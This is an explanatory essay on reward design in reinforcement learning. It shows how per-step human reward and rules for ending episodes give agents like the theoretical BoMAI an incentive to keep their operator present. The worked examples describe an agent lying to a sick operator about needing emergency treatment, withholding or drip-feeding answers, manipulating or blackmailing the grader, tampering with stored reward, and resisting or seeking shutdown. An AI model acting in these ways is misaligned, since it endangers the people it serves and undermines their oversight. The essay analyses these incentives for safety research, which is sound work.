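# Human-given reward and the incentive to keep the operator present: how the timing of reward and the ending of episodes shape what an AI agent wants from the person who rewards it

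## An agent rewarded by a person: the basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and over many rounds shifts toward the actions that bring larger rewards. Often a second program calculates the reward, as when a chess-playing agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. But nobody has a formula for a good essay, so a person, called the operator, has to read what the agent wrote and enter a grade. An agent that plans for high grades can gain by influencing the operator, sometimes in ways that have nothing to do with writing better essays.

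*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) divides reinforcement learning into three jobs. The first is to construct a reward signal that expresses satisfaction with the agent. The second is to design an algorithm that learns to pick actions with high expected reward. The third, where the trouble arises, is to ensure that solving the task brings the agent more reward than anything else it could do.

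### Reward, return and horizon

The same paper describes a design called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. Nobody can run it, since it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many rival models of the world, but its description is unusually precise about what the agent and the operator each type, and when. The agent's action is text on a screen. The operator reads it and types back an observation, which is also text, and a reward between 0 and 1. That exchange is one step. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action based on everything that has happened so far. An episode is a stretch of interaction with a start and an end, over which the agent's rewards add up.

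The sum is the return, and the return is what the agent maximises. In its general form it includes a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and n is the number of steps. The agent does not know the rewards in advance, so it maximises the expected value of G. The agent's horizon is how far ahead rewards still count. It is long when γ is near 1, and when γ is 0 only the next reward counts.

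Suppose an agent has three questions to answer and can give either slick or careful answers. Slick answers impress the operator once, before the operator sees through them, while careful answers earn little reward at first and more later.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return, γ = 0 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slick answers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
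| Careful answers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.03 | 2.30 |

For the careful plan at γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 2.03. The agent prefers the slick answers when γ is below about 0.43 and the careful ones when it is above, even though the operator grades the same way in both cases.

An agent is myopic if it gives no weight to reward beyond a short horizon, but people differ on how short. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a very myopic learner as one that picks each action to maximise the next reward. The "myopic" in BoMAI is milder, since the agent ignores reward from later episodes but adds up all the rewards in the current one at full weight, as in the last column of the table.

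The agent can therefore have an interest in the operator's company. In the interview, the host offers dog training as a case where only the next reward counts, but Cohen is not so sure. The dog has to be in the same room as its owner to get the treat, and a dog that plans may come into the room for that reason. The agent in the table also needs the operator to be present to get its reward. If the operator leaves after the second question, and a step that never happens counts as zero, the careful plan yields 1.22 at γ = 0.9 instead of 2.03. Keeping the operator there for one more question is worth 0.81 to the agent, which is more than it gets for answering the first one. This extra return from a longer stay is the retention incentive.

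### Four places where the number can go up

People use "reward" for several things that usually move together. Suppose the operator asks for a proof. "Reward" could then refer to the soundness of the proof, the operator's opinion after reading it, the number the operator types, say 0.9, or the number the machine stores for the learning algorithm to read. Ordinarily, a good proof leads to a good opinion, a high entry and a high stored value, so there is no need to ask which of them the agent is pursuing. But a capable agent could raise its return by influencing any of the four.

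It could write a better proof, which is what everyone hoped for.

The agent could also raise its reward through judgement manipulation, which means changing how the operator judges without doing the task any better. Cohen and colleagues concede that BoMAI has an incentive to provide a convincing solution, and that the setup selects for correct solutions only as far as the operator can recognise them.

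The act of entering a number gives the agent other ways to increase its reward. Somebody has to be there to type, so more time with the operator means more entries, which gives the agent an incentive to keep the operator present. The number also need not match the operator's opinion. A person can think a proof is worthless and still type 1.0, under threat for instance, and Cohen and colleagues discuss an agent that tries blackmail.

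The computer also stores the number the operator gives as a reward. Cohen and colleagues first describe the rewards of a finished episode as set in stone, then correct themselves: "In fact, they are set in silicon." An agent that models its surroundings well might consider what would happen if a certain memory cell changed later. Its whole past fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number the operator gives and the hypothesis that reward is the number the computer has stored. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has touched the memory, so experience alone gives the agent no reason to choose the one its designers intended.

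In the interview, Cohen makes the same point with a box that displays a number for how good the world is and a camera that reads the display for the agent. The agent could test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The test would show that the reward is the number the camera sees. Cohen doesn't expect every agent to run such a test. For a chess program, the idea that it lives on a planet with a computer whose output it could alter is so much more complicated than the idea that winning is rewarded that the experiment isn't worth running.

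Reward tampering is interfering with the input device, the record or the process that produces the number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it by separating the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly starts out paying +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The agent can correct this by visiting the user's square, but it can also visit other squares that flip the signs. The optimal standard agent makes both objects pay +1 and collects them all. No single step looks malicious, and the agent follows this policy because it yields the highest observed reward.

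Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" more broadly than the definition above, to include a social media algorithm that, on one hypothesis, influences users' emotions to collect more likes. The narrower definition classes this as judgement manipulation. The distinction is useful in practice because sealing the keyboard and write-protecting the memory would stop tampering but not flattery. Some cases are awkward to classify under either definition. An operator who has always overrated long answers will overrate this agent's long answers, even though the agent has changed neither the operator's judgement nor the machine. Everitt and colleagues would class this as gaming a faulty reward function, which they treat as a separate problem.

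### When influence pays: the control incentive

In the retention incentive, judgement manipulation and tampering, the agent's action affects its return through some part of the world. The agent has a control incentive when it has a reason to influence such a part because doing so raises the return. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) roughly describes this as a case where the agent can benefit from controlling the thing, or would be worse off if it lost control of it.

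*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely as an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has this incentive on a variable X if choosing how its action affects X, separately from how the action affects everything else, would change its expected return. Let U be the return, and let U(X_d) be the return when X takes the value it would have had under some other action d, while the rest of the world responds to the action the agent really took. Formally, there is an incentive on X if E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy.

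The definition comes with a test that needs only a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence X only if a path runs from its decision, through X, to the return. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may gain by shaping the user's opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changed opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to shape them.

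When an agent has an operator, one path runs from the agent's answer to whether the operator stays, then to how many grades arrive, and so to the return. The operator's opinion and the memory cell also lie on paths from the answer to the return. If the agent counts only reward from this episode and the episode ends today, the operator's mood next week is not on any such path.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a missing path in a diagram rules an incentive out, while a path that is present shows only that an incentive may exist. They also acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that the arrows don't show how large an incentive is relative to others. In addition, the diagram shows the real world, whereas the agent acts on its own model of the world. If the model contains a path that reality lacks, the agent may act on it anyway. This difficulty underlies the two hypotheses about stored reward, and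 Cohen and colleagues themselves conclude that a reassuring diagram does not establish that the agent will behave well.

### Planning for reward and habits left by reward

An incentive also differs from a motive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from control over something. A system can benefit from the operator's presence even if nothing inside it has ever computed that benefit.

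At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the single most probable model of the world and computes the policy with the highest expected total reward under that model. It follows that policy unless a human mentor is choosing the actions for that episode. If keeping the operator in the room raises the expected total, the optimal policy does so, and the incentive arguments therefore apply directly to an agent like this.

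Most systems trained with reward work differently. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's routines for spotting trash and grabbing it. If the robot then comes to understand that the button causes the strengthening, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its rewarded thoughts were about trash and none were about buttons. He limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, a family of training methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly without having it plan through a model of the world. He grants that AIXI, the theoretical agent from which BoMAI descends, is explicitly a reward-maximiser. Researchers disagree about whether very capable trained systems would come to seek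 reward.

The incentives still affect a trained system, but through training. Suppose trainers grade a chat system after every reply, and replies that end in a question keep people talking and so collect more grades in total. If the training method credits each reply with the grades that follow it, the habit of ending on a question grows stronger. The system can develop this habit without representing an operator who might leave. The person talking to it may be unable to tell the habit from a plan to keep them there.

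A planner and a system trained into habits behave differently when circumstances change. A planner can try a new trick as soon as its model predicts a gain, whereas a habit forms only if the behavior, or something like it, occurred in training and was rewarded. If the reward rule changes, a planner adjusts as soon as it learns of the new rule, but a trained system keeps its old habits until somebody trains it again. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while they act in the world where the reward arises. They expect many of their results to carry over to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

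### What the operator is there for

Cohen and colleagues rely on the sealed room, and on the episode ending before its door opens, to keep BoMAI harmless. A human operator reads and grades every output, but they do not count this as a safeguard: "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure." For simple tasks, they write, an automated reward-giver could replace the operator. The operator is there to widen the range of tasks, because nobody knows how to write a program that scores the quality of an argument or the promise of a research agenda.

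A person who hands out reward may also notice that something is wrong and stop. But in three of the four places where the reward can be increased, the agent gains by getting around that person's judgment, either by influencing their opinion, by controlling what they type or by tampering with the machine they type into. The agent has more to gain from influencing the operator when more of its return depends on them.

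The operator's presence is worth as much to the agent as the reward that still depends on it, and a designer can set how much reward that is. The operator might grade every answer or enter a single number for the whole session. If they leave early, the missing steps might count as zero or as some other value. Do the agent's incentives depend on when the reward comes and what happens to its return when the session ends?

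## Reward at every step and the gain from keeping the operator

BoMAI's operator enters a reward after every step, and if the operator leaves early, the remaining steps count as zero reward. The agent therefore gains reward by keeping the operator in the room, even when the operator urgently needs to be somewhere else.

### The room and the door

BoMAI's computer sits in the wall of a sealed room, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. In an elaborate version sketched by Cohen and colleagues, the operator works in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, a second concrete box and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass, since there is no keyboard. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build this version.

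An episode has a fixed number of steps, m, and at each one the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. The computer then completes the episode before the door opens, giving the agent a reward of 0 and an empty reply for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. The designers also cap how long an episode can run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the later journal version, keeps all of these rules.

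The door rule is meant to settle every reward before anything the agent says can reach the outside world, and the designers' argument that BoMAI won't seek power there depends on this. The rule wasn't meant to affect how the agent treats the operator. But if the operator leaves early, the agent gets zero for every remaining step, the same as if the operator had stayed and entered the lowest possible reward each time.

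### What the missing steps are worth

Suppose the operator is deciding whether to leave after step k. If they go, the agent keeps what it has earned so far and gets zero for the other m − k steps. If they stay to the end, it also gets the rewards for those steps. BoMAI doesn't discount within an episode, so the retention incentive is

E[rₖ₊₁ + rₖ₊₂ + … + rₘ | the operator stays] − 0 = (m − k) × r̄

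where r̄ is the average reward the agent expects for each remaining step. The minus zero is there because a designer could credit the missing steps with some other amount. The rewards from steps 1 to k don't appear, so an agent that has already earned a lot has just as much reason to prolong the session as one that has earned nothing.

An answer can now affect the return in two ways, through the grade it gets and through the chance that the operator leaves after reading it. Say that at step k a true answer would earn a and a false one b, and that the operator leaves with probability p after the true answer and q after the false one. If later steps earn r̄ on average in either case, the false answer brings the higher return when

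(p − q) × (m − k) × r̄ > a − b

The right side is the bonus the operator gives the agent for telling the truth. The left side is what the agent loses because telling the truth makes the operator more likely to leave.

### The emergency question

An early version of the BoMAI paper appeared in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019). In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency medical treatment. The correct answer is yes, but Dai wrote that the agent would say no, because after a yes the operator would leave the room and the agent would get 0 reward for the rest of the episode.

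Dai added that this was maybe not a big deal, but he offered the case as a kind of counterexample to the draft's claim that BoMAI, even if it became omniscient, "would continue to accomplish whatever task we wanted". Omniscience doesn't help here, because the agent can know that the operator is ill and still give the wrong answer, since it also knows what the operator would do with the right one.

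Dai gave no numbers, so suppose an episode has 20 steps and the operator asks the question at the first step. If the agent says yes, the operator is grateful, enters a 1 and runs for the door. The other 19 steps earn 0, so the total is 1. If the agent says no, the operator finds this reassuring but unremarkable and stays to ask about other things, entering 0.7 at every step. The total is 20 × 0.7 = 14.

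The false answer earns 0.3 less on the first grade and 19 × 0.7 = 13.3 more afterwards. The operator can't raise the grade for the truth, since 1 is the maximum. They could lower every other grade, but the false answer still earns more in total as long as its average over the 20 steps is above 0.05. The agent also doesn't have to be sure that a yes would end the session. By the inequality above, a yes only has to make departure about 2.3 percentage points more likely than a no does (0.3 divided by 13.3).

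The table gives the extra return from the false answer for other episode lengths and levels of usual reward. As before, the question comes at the first step, and the true answer earns 1 and ends the session.

| Steps in the episode (m) | Usual reward 0.3 | Usual reward 0.7 | Usual reward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
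| 100 | 29 | 69 | 89 |

The gap is m × r̄ − 1, so it grows with both the length of the episode and the usual reward. The dependence on reward is unfortunate, because the more useful the operator finds the agent, the more the agent has to lose when the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become vastly better than a human at collecting reward. If they are right, its retention incentive would rise with its competence.

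Their main result about BoMAI's competence doesn't rule this behaviour out either. They prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. In the emergency case, an honest mentor collects 1, so an agent that lies and collects 14 meets that standard.

The agent has a limited interest in the operator's health, since somebody has to enter the rewards. If the operator would collapse after step c and no more rewards would arrive, the false answer brings in a total of 0.7 × c, which is more than 1 once c reaches 2.

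It also makes no difference to BoMAI if the operator finds out later. Suppose they survive, learn from a doctor that the agent was wrong, and come back the next day determined to give it only zeros. BoMAI gives no weight to reward from later episodes, so the prospect of those zeros doesn't affect what it says today. An agent with a longer horizon might tell the truth to protect its reputation. BoMAI's myopia is meant to keep it from scheming about the outside world, but it also removes this reason for honesty.

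All of this assumes that the agent knows it will get no reward after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn this early, well before it has an accurate picture of the outside world, and they suggest teaching it repeatedly during the episodes that the mentor controls. They intend this as reassurance, because an agent with this belief has no use for plans that take effect after the door opens, but the same belief is also the agent's reason to keep the door shut.

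### Ways to keep someone in a room

The agent can earn slightly more by telling the truth at the last step than by lying throughout. Suppose it keeps the operator occupied for 19 steps, earning 0.7 at each, and says at step 20 that the symptoms need urgent treatment. If the operator still gives that answer a 1, the total is 14.3, compared with 14 for lying at every step. The agent loses no reward if the operator leaves after step 20, so at that point the truth pays more. So the agent has an incentive to withhold the answer until the end, which for someone having a stroke may be nearly as bad as never giving it.

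For less urgent questions, the agent can spread the answer out. Suppose the operator wants a proof and will leave once they have it. The agent earns 1 for giving the whole proof at once, but 14 for giving it in twenty instalments rewarded at 0.7 each. Even if the slow pace annoys the operator and they give only 0.2 per instalment, the agent earns 4. The operator can't easily tell when the agent is doing this, because the screen shows only a limited amount of text at each step and some answers do need several steps.

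The agent could also give the operator new things to ask about. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai worries about a run of answers that feel extremely insightful and invite further questions. His concern was that such answers might win over the operator's judgement, but they would also keep the operator present. The agent would not have to say anything false. A good doctor also asks follow-up questions, and the operator would have trouble telling a question that narrows down the diagnosis from one that uses up another step.

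Finally, the agent could argue that the operator shouldn't leave. It might say that it has nearly finished something important, or that the symptoms will pass if the operator sits still. It can't lock the door, since the operator controls the button. It can only produce text, so each of these methods depends on the operator choosing to stay.

A second agent in the room might help by pointing out the lie. Cohen and colleagues describe a variant based on AI debate, a proposal in which two agents argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question and a human then decides who was right. They put both debaters in the room with the operator, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the emergency case, the debater arguing for yes has a strong incentive to show that the operator is ill. But if it succeeds halfway through, the operator leaves and it loses, so it does better to save its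 most alarming evidence for the end. The operator at least hears the case for yes before deciding, which is better than hearing only a lone agent say no, though how much better depends on how long the debate lasts.

### Which tasks can the operator reward?

Cohen replied to Dai that he had been "a bit sloppy" in writing that BoMAI would accomplish whatever task we wanted. The task has to be one that a human operator can convert into a reward without leaving. He wrote that giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator qualifies, but giving the true answer to a difficult question doesn't, because the operator can't tell from inside the room whether it is true. He thought this covered Dai's example.

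The operator's inability to check answers explains part of the problem. The operator can't confirm a diagnosis without going to a hospital, so BoMAI's reward can only reflect how convincing the diagnosis sounds, and this would be true even if the operator never left. But in the worked example, the operator believes the true answer and gives it the highest possible grade before reaching for the button. The agent still prefers the false answer, so the operator's failure to recognise the truth can't be the cause.

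This is clearer when the answer is easy to check. Suppose the operator brings in a long calculation with a mistake in it and plans to go home once the mistake is found. The agent points to line 31, and the operator checks it, enters a 1 and leaves. The operator has converted the task into a reward without leaving the room, as Cohen requires. But the agent gets only 1 for finding the mistake, when it would get 14 for twenty steps of promising progress at 0.7 each.

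Cohen could narrow the claim further by excluding any task whose completion sends the operator out. This would be consistent, but it would exclude many tasks, because people tend to leave once they have what they came for. It would even affect the use he suggests in the same discussion, where an eminent cancer researcher goes in to ask for a research proposal and then leaves to test it. A proposal good enough to test gives the researcher a reason to leave, so the agent gets more reward by keeping the proposal nearly finished until the last step.

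Some tasks give the agent no incentive to keep the operator present. If the operator has decided to stay for all 20 steps whatever happens, the two departure probabilities are equal, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the agent gives whichever answer gets the better grade. An operator working a fixed shift might come close to this, though a medical emergency could still make them leave early.

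Later in the thread, Dai described the agent's incentive to keep the operator in the room as long as possible. He suggested giving a single total reward for the episode, which he thought would partially address his example. The version of the paper published in 2020 still contains the sentence he had challenged. The introduction of the 2021 version omits it, though Cohen and colleagues still describe an algorithm that people can direct to solve arbitrary tasks at least as well as humans.

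### Why a time limit is not enough

The limit on the episode helps by capping what the agent can gain from keeping the operator. No step earns more than 1, so the return can't exceed m, and the gain after step k can't exceed m − k. In an episode that could go on forever, an agent that doesn't discount would have no such cap, and no single grade could outweigh the possible reward from more steps. Discounting also caps the gain. At γ = 0.95, an endless series of 0.7 rewards is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14, the same as 20 undiscounted steps at 0.7 each.

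But a ceiling of 14 is still far above 1. For the true answer to win at the first step, m × r̄ has to be below 1, and with a usual reward of 0.7 this means an episode of a single step. Even two steps are too many, as the table shows. In the 20-step episode, the false answer still brings 1.4 against 1 at step 19, and the true answer wins only at step 20. An operator who knew this could save their most important question for the last step, if it can wait.

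Very short episodes also have a drawback. In the same comment as the emergency example, Dai pointed out that BoMAI seems limited to questions whose answers the operator can evaluate correctly within one episode. He suggested making the episodes very long and letting several people into the room to evaluate the answer together. Going from 20 steps to 100 would give those people five times as many exchanges in which to catch a bad answer, but it would also raise the gain from the false answer from 13 to 69. The agent would also have to keep all of them in the room, because the episode ends as soon as any one of them presses the button.

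## What the ending of an episode is worth to the agent

BoMAI's missing steps count as 0, which is also the lowest grade the operator can enter. Because the scale starts at 0, the operator's departure is bad for the agent, even though the designers never decided that it should be. If the same operator graded from −1 to 0, a missing step would still count as 0, but that would now be the best possible reward. Whether the agent has an incentive to end the episode or prolong it depends on whether ending gives it more or less reward than continuing would.

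### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward the operator enters. With c = −1, a grade of 0.7 becomes −0.3 and a grade of 1 becomes 0. A good answer still beats a bad one by the same margin, so we might expect the agent to behave as before.

Whether it does depends on the length of the episodes. Take a policy with expected return E[G], without discounting, and let N be the number of rewards the operator enters in an episode. Each of those rewards changes by c, so the new expected return is

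E[G] + c × E[N]

If every policy leads to episodes of the same length n, every return changes by c × n, so the differences between policies and their ranking stay the same.

If the lengths differ, the constant counts more often for a policy with longer episodes. Let A be a policy with a higher return and longer episodes than policy B. After the shift, A's lead over B is

(E[G_A] − E[G_B]) + c × (E[N_A] − E[N_B])

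Because E[N_A] − E[N_B] is positive, the ranking of A and B always reverses once c falls below −(E[G_A] − E[G_B]) ÷ (E[N_A] − E[N_B]).

In the emergency example, the true answer earns 1 and ends a 20-step session after one step, while the false answer earns 14 over all 20 steps. The returns differ by 13 and the lengths by 19, so the two answers break even when the reward at each step is shifted by −13/19, or about −0.68.

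| Added to each reward | True answer, operator leaves | False answer, operator stays | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 34 | the false answer |
| 0 | 1 | 14 | the false answer |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | the false answer |
| −13/19 | 0.32 | 0.32 | neither |
| −1 | 0 | −6 | the true answer |

Subtracting 1 from each reward stops the agent from telling a sick operator that they are well, but only because the truth makes the operator leave. It also gives the agent a reason to tell a healthy operator that they are sick. If a healthy operator asks the same question, an honest "no" keeps them there for 20 steps at 0.7, which comes to −6 after the shift. A false alarm sends them to the hospital, and even if they enter the lowest grade before leaving, the agent's total is only −1.

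All of this assumes that the missing steps still count as 0. If the computer adds c to them as well, both plans contain 20 rewards, so both totals change by 20c and the false answer stays 13 ahead. The value of ending an episode early therefore depends on the gap between the usual reward and the credit for a missing step.

### What to credit for a missing step

A designer can also leave the grades alone and change the departure payoff, which is what the agent receives for the steps that remain when the operator leaves early. Let d be the credit for each missing step. If the operator leaves after step k of m, and the agent expected an average reward of r̄ for the remaining steps, the retention incentive is

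(m − k) × (r̄ − d)

The agent gains from keeping the operator when r̄ is above d and from sending them away when r̄ is below d. Crediting each missing step with 0.68 affects the agent's choice in the same way as subtracting 0.68 from every grade.

A one-time reward of 13 when the operator leaves has the same effect in the emergency example, because it raises the value of the true answer to 14, but this works only at the first step. If the agent gets 13 whenever the operator leaves early, it can earn 0.7 at each of the first 19 steps and drive the operator out just before the last one, for a total of 26.3. The one-time reward therefore has to shrink as the session goes on.

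The designer might instead repeat the last reward for every missing step, assuming that an operator who left satisfied would have stayed satisfied. The true answer then brings 20 against 14, but the agent now gains by sending the operator away at a high point. If it has earned 0.7 ten times and then gets a 1 with nine steps left, those steps bring 9 if the operator leaves now, and would normally bring 6.3. So the agent has a reason to say there is nothing left to discuss after its best answer, and to keep the operator there after a poor one until the rewards recover. Crediting the average reward so far cuts the gain in this case from 2.7 to about 0.25, but it makes no difference at the first step, where the average equals the last reward.

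| Credit for the 19 missing steps | True answer | False answer | When the agent wants the operator to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 14 | Never |
| A lump sum of 13 | 14 | 14 | Just before the last step |
| 0.7 for each step | 14.3 | 14 | No preference |
| The last reward, repeated | 20 | 14 | After an unusually high grade |
| 1 for each step | 20 | 14 | As early as possible |

With a credit of 0.7, the true answer leads by 0.3, which is the difference between the two grades. The agent's choice then depends only on how the operator judges the answers. But a credit of 0.7 is right only for an agent that expects a reward of 0.7 per step. An agent that expects 0.9 still gains 0.2 for every step the operator stays, and one that expects 0.3 gains 0.4 for every step the operator misses.

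The balance is hard to achieve in general. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that an agent meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even when it has to give something up to do so. Training an agent to be indifferent to how long its episodes last is one way to aim for the balance directly.

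Discounting also weakens the retention incentive, because it shrinks the value of the steps the agent would miss. If missing steps count as 0, the false answer is worth

0.7 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁹)

against 1 for the true one. At γ = 0.3 this comes to 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1, since the later terms are tiny, so staying wins once the discount factor passes about 0.3. At γ = 0.5 the false answer is worth 1.4, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 6.1. An agent whose usual grade is 0.9 starts to prefer the lie at a γ of about 0.1.

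A designer could keep γ below 0.3, but such an agent would give a reward four steps away less than 1% of the weight of the next one. The agent with three questions, described earlier, preferred careful answers to slick ones only when γ was above about 0.43, so no single discount factor makes the agent both honest in the emergency and careful with the three questions.

### Death as a reward of zero

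An agent can count everything after an ending as zero even if nobody designed it to. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, the theoretical ancestor of BoMAI. AIXI weighs every computable model of its surroundings, and some of those models assign probabilities to the next input that add up to less than 1. For example, a model might give one input a probability of 0.6 and the only other input 0.3, which leaves 0.1 assigned to no input at all.

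Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more inputs and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising its return treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where its reward is always 0.

The sign of the rewards then determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is ever negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as some alternative is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. This is because death counts as zero, which is the worst outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 but the best when they range from −1 to 0. They describe the reward range as a setting that controls the agent's drive to preserve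 itself.

An operator's departure differs from the agent's own death in what the agent can learn from it. AIXI can never observe its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it grows more confident that there was no risk, and its estimate of the danger on the path it follows goes to zero, however dangerous that path is. BoMAI still exists after the operator leaves and has a series of zero rewards on record, so it can learn what makes people leave.

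There is also some doubt about whether the missing probability should be read as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) compares two definitions of an agent's value that differ only when probability is missing, and under one of them rewards after death don't count. The operator's departure in BoMAI leaves less room for interpretation, because the computer records the rewards as zero.

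### Survival bonuses in trained systems

Engineers who train robots add a constant to the reward on purpose. A training episode usually ends when the robot falls over, so a small reward at every time step gives the robot an incentive to stay upright. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from recordings of human motion, includes such a constant to discourage early endings.

Sometimes the constant term in the reward supplies most of the agent's incentive to survive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − f for a simulated body with muscles, where f is a penalty for effort. An agent trained on this full reward had an estimated 0.691 chance of surviving, compared with 0.683 for an agent trained on survival alone. Removing the effort penalty did not improve survival because the constant 1 already gave the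 agent a substantial incentive to survive.

The same pressure causes trouble when the agent ought to finish. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined imitation learning in which a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's actions from an expert's. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's. One common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative, while the state after the episode ends implicitly earns 0.

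In their example, the expert goes straight from a start to a middle state and then to a goal. The agent can also step back from the middle to the start, which earns roughly nothing because the expert never does it. The step to the middle earns 0.3, the step to the goal earns 0.477, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Copying the expert gives a return of 0.77, while going back once before finishing gives 1.06, so the agent earns more imitation reward by doing something the expert never did.

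Kostrikov and colleagues also tried an untrained discriminator that gave every action the same positive reward. Although this reward carried no information about the expert, a simulated one-legged robot trained on it still reached about a third of the expert's score, in a task whose own score includes a survival bonus. The always-positive formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to finish its task quickly, despite 600 human demonstrations. A third formula allows rewards of either sign, but early in training the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

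They learn a reward for the ending instead of assuming it is worth 0. They mark the state after the ending, and the discriminator estimates whether the expert would have reached it. For an agent with an operator, the equivalent would be to learn from examples of when clients leave a good adviser.

An operator who grades from 0 to 1 unintentionally rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a tendency among human trainers to give positive rewards would have the same effect on a scale that allows negative ones. Fitting a reward function to people's choices between clips of behaviour doesn't remove the problem. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and predicts the same choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this shift can still change which policy is best. *Learning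 Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that an arbitrary constant can determine whether the agent has any incentive to end the task.

Both papers close the gap by setting the reward after an episode ends to 0. This assumes that people see the time after an ending as worth nothing, but the 2022 paper acknowledges that they may not, for instance if finishing frees the agent for other work. In the emergency example, that time matters because the operator gets treated after the session ends.

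*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) avoided the problem by removing endings that depend on the agent's behaviour, because those endings gave the agent information about the task that was supposed to come from people. In Atari, the experimenters hid the ends of games from the agent. The documentation for `imitation`, a software library for this kind of training, includes a warning titled "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful".

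In a trained system, the effect of the reward's sign also depends on the training method. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies language models trained with PPO, a widely used method, on a reward for the finished response. PPO averages its error signal over all the tokens (word fragments) in a response, so a longer response dilutes a penalty. With a common setting of PPO, positive rewards favour shorter responses and negative rewards favour longer ones. This is the reverse of what a planner would do if it got the reward at every step, and it comes from the training method, not from any benefit of a longer response.

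### True endings and cut-offs

A reward of 0 after an episode ends makes sense when nothing more could have happened. But many episodes end only because the designers reset the simulation after a fixed time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue that the learning method has to treat the two cases differently.

Many methods keep a running estimate, v(s), of the reward still to come from a situation s. After a step with reward r that leads to a new situation s′, they adjust the estimate for the old situation toward a target:

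- If the episode truly ended, the target is r.
- If it continues, or if only the time limit stopped it, the target is r + γ × v(s′).

The second target includes the reward the agent could have expected if the episode had continued. Gymnasium is a popular library of training environments, and its documentation page *Handling Time Limits* explains the same distinction to programmers.

The choice visibly affects behaviour. When the return covered only 300 steps, the one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because the fall did not reduce its return. When Pardo and colleagues included the estimated future reward at each cut-off, the robot could hop for at least a million steps after training on episodes of 200.

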